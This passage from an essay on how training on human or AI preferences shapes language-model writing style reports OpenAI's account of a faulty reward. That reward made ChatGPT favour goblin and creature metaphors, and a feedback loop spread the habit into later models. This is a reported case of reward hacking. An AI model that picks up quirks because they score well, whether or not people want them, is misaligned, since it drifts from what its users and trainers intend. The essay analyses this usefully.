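| Singh and colleagues | Examples from Arena | GPT-4o as judge |

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training on human choices can change a model's style, because they counted characters and headings directly. Their reward model may still have exaggerated what the raters wanted. None of the four cases tests whether training on people's choices makes fiction more ornate. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't test it either, since its helpfulness reward was based on an LLM judge's choices.

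Companies seem to have published little in 2026 about whether they have changed their writing raters or the instructions they give them, though OpenAI has described one change to a reward. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a signal meant to reward good answers accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures.

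The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses in the other styles. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to those styles. This is a clear case of a small, rewarded feature of style becoming a habit, but it isn't evidence that raters like goblins.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI's employees noticed as soon as they began testing it for coding, where such words stand out. They might have taken much longer to notice a subtler habit, such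 as adding one more metaphor to every paragraph.
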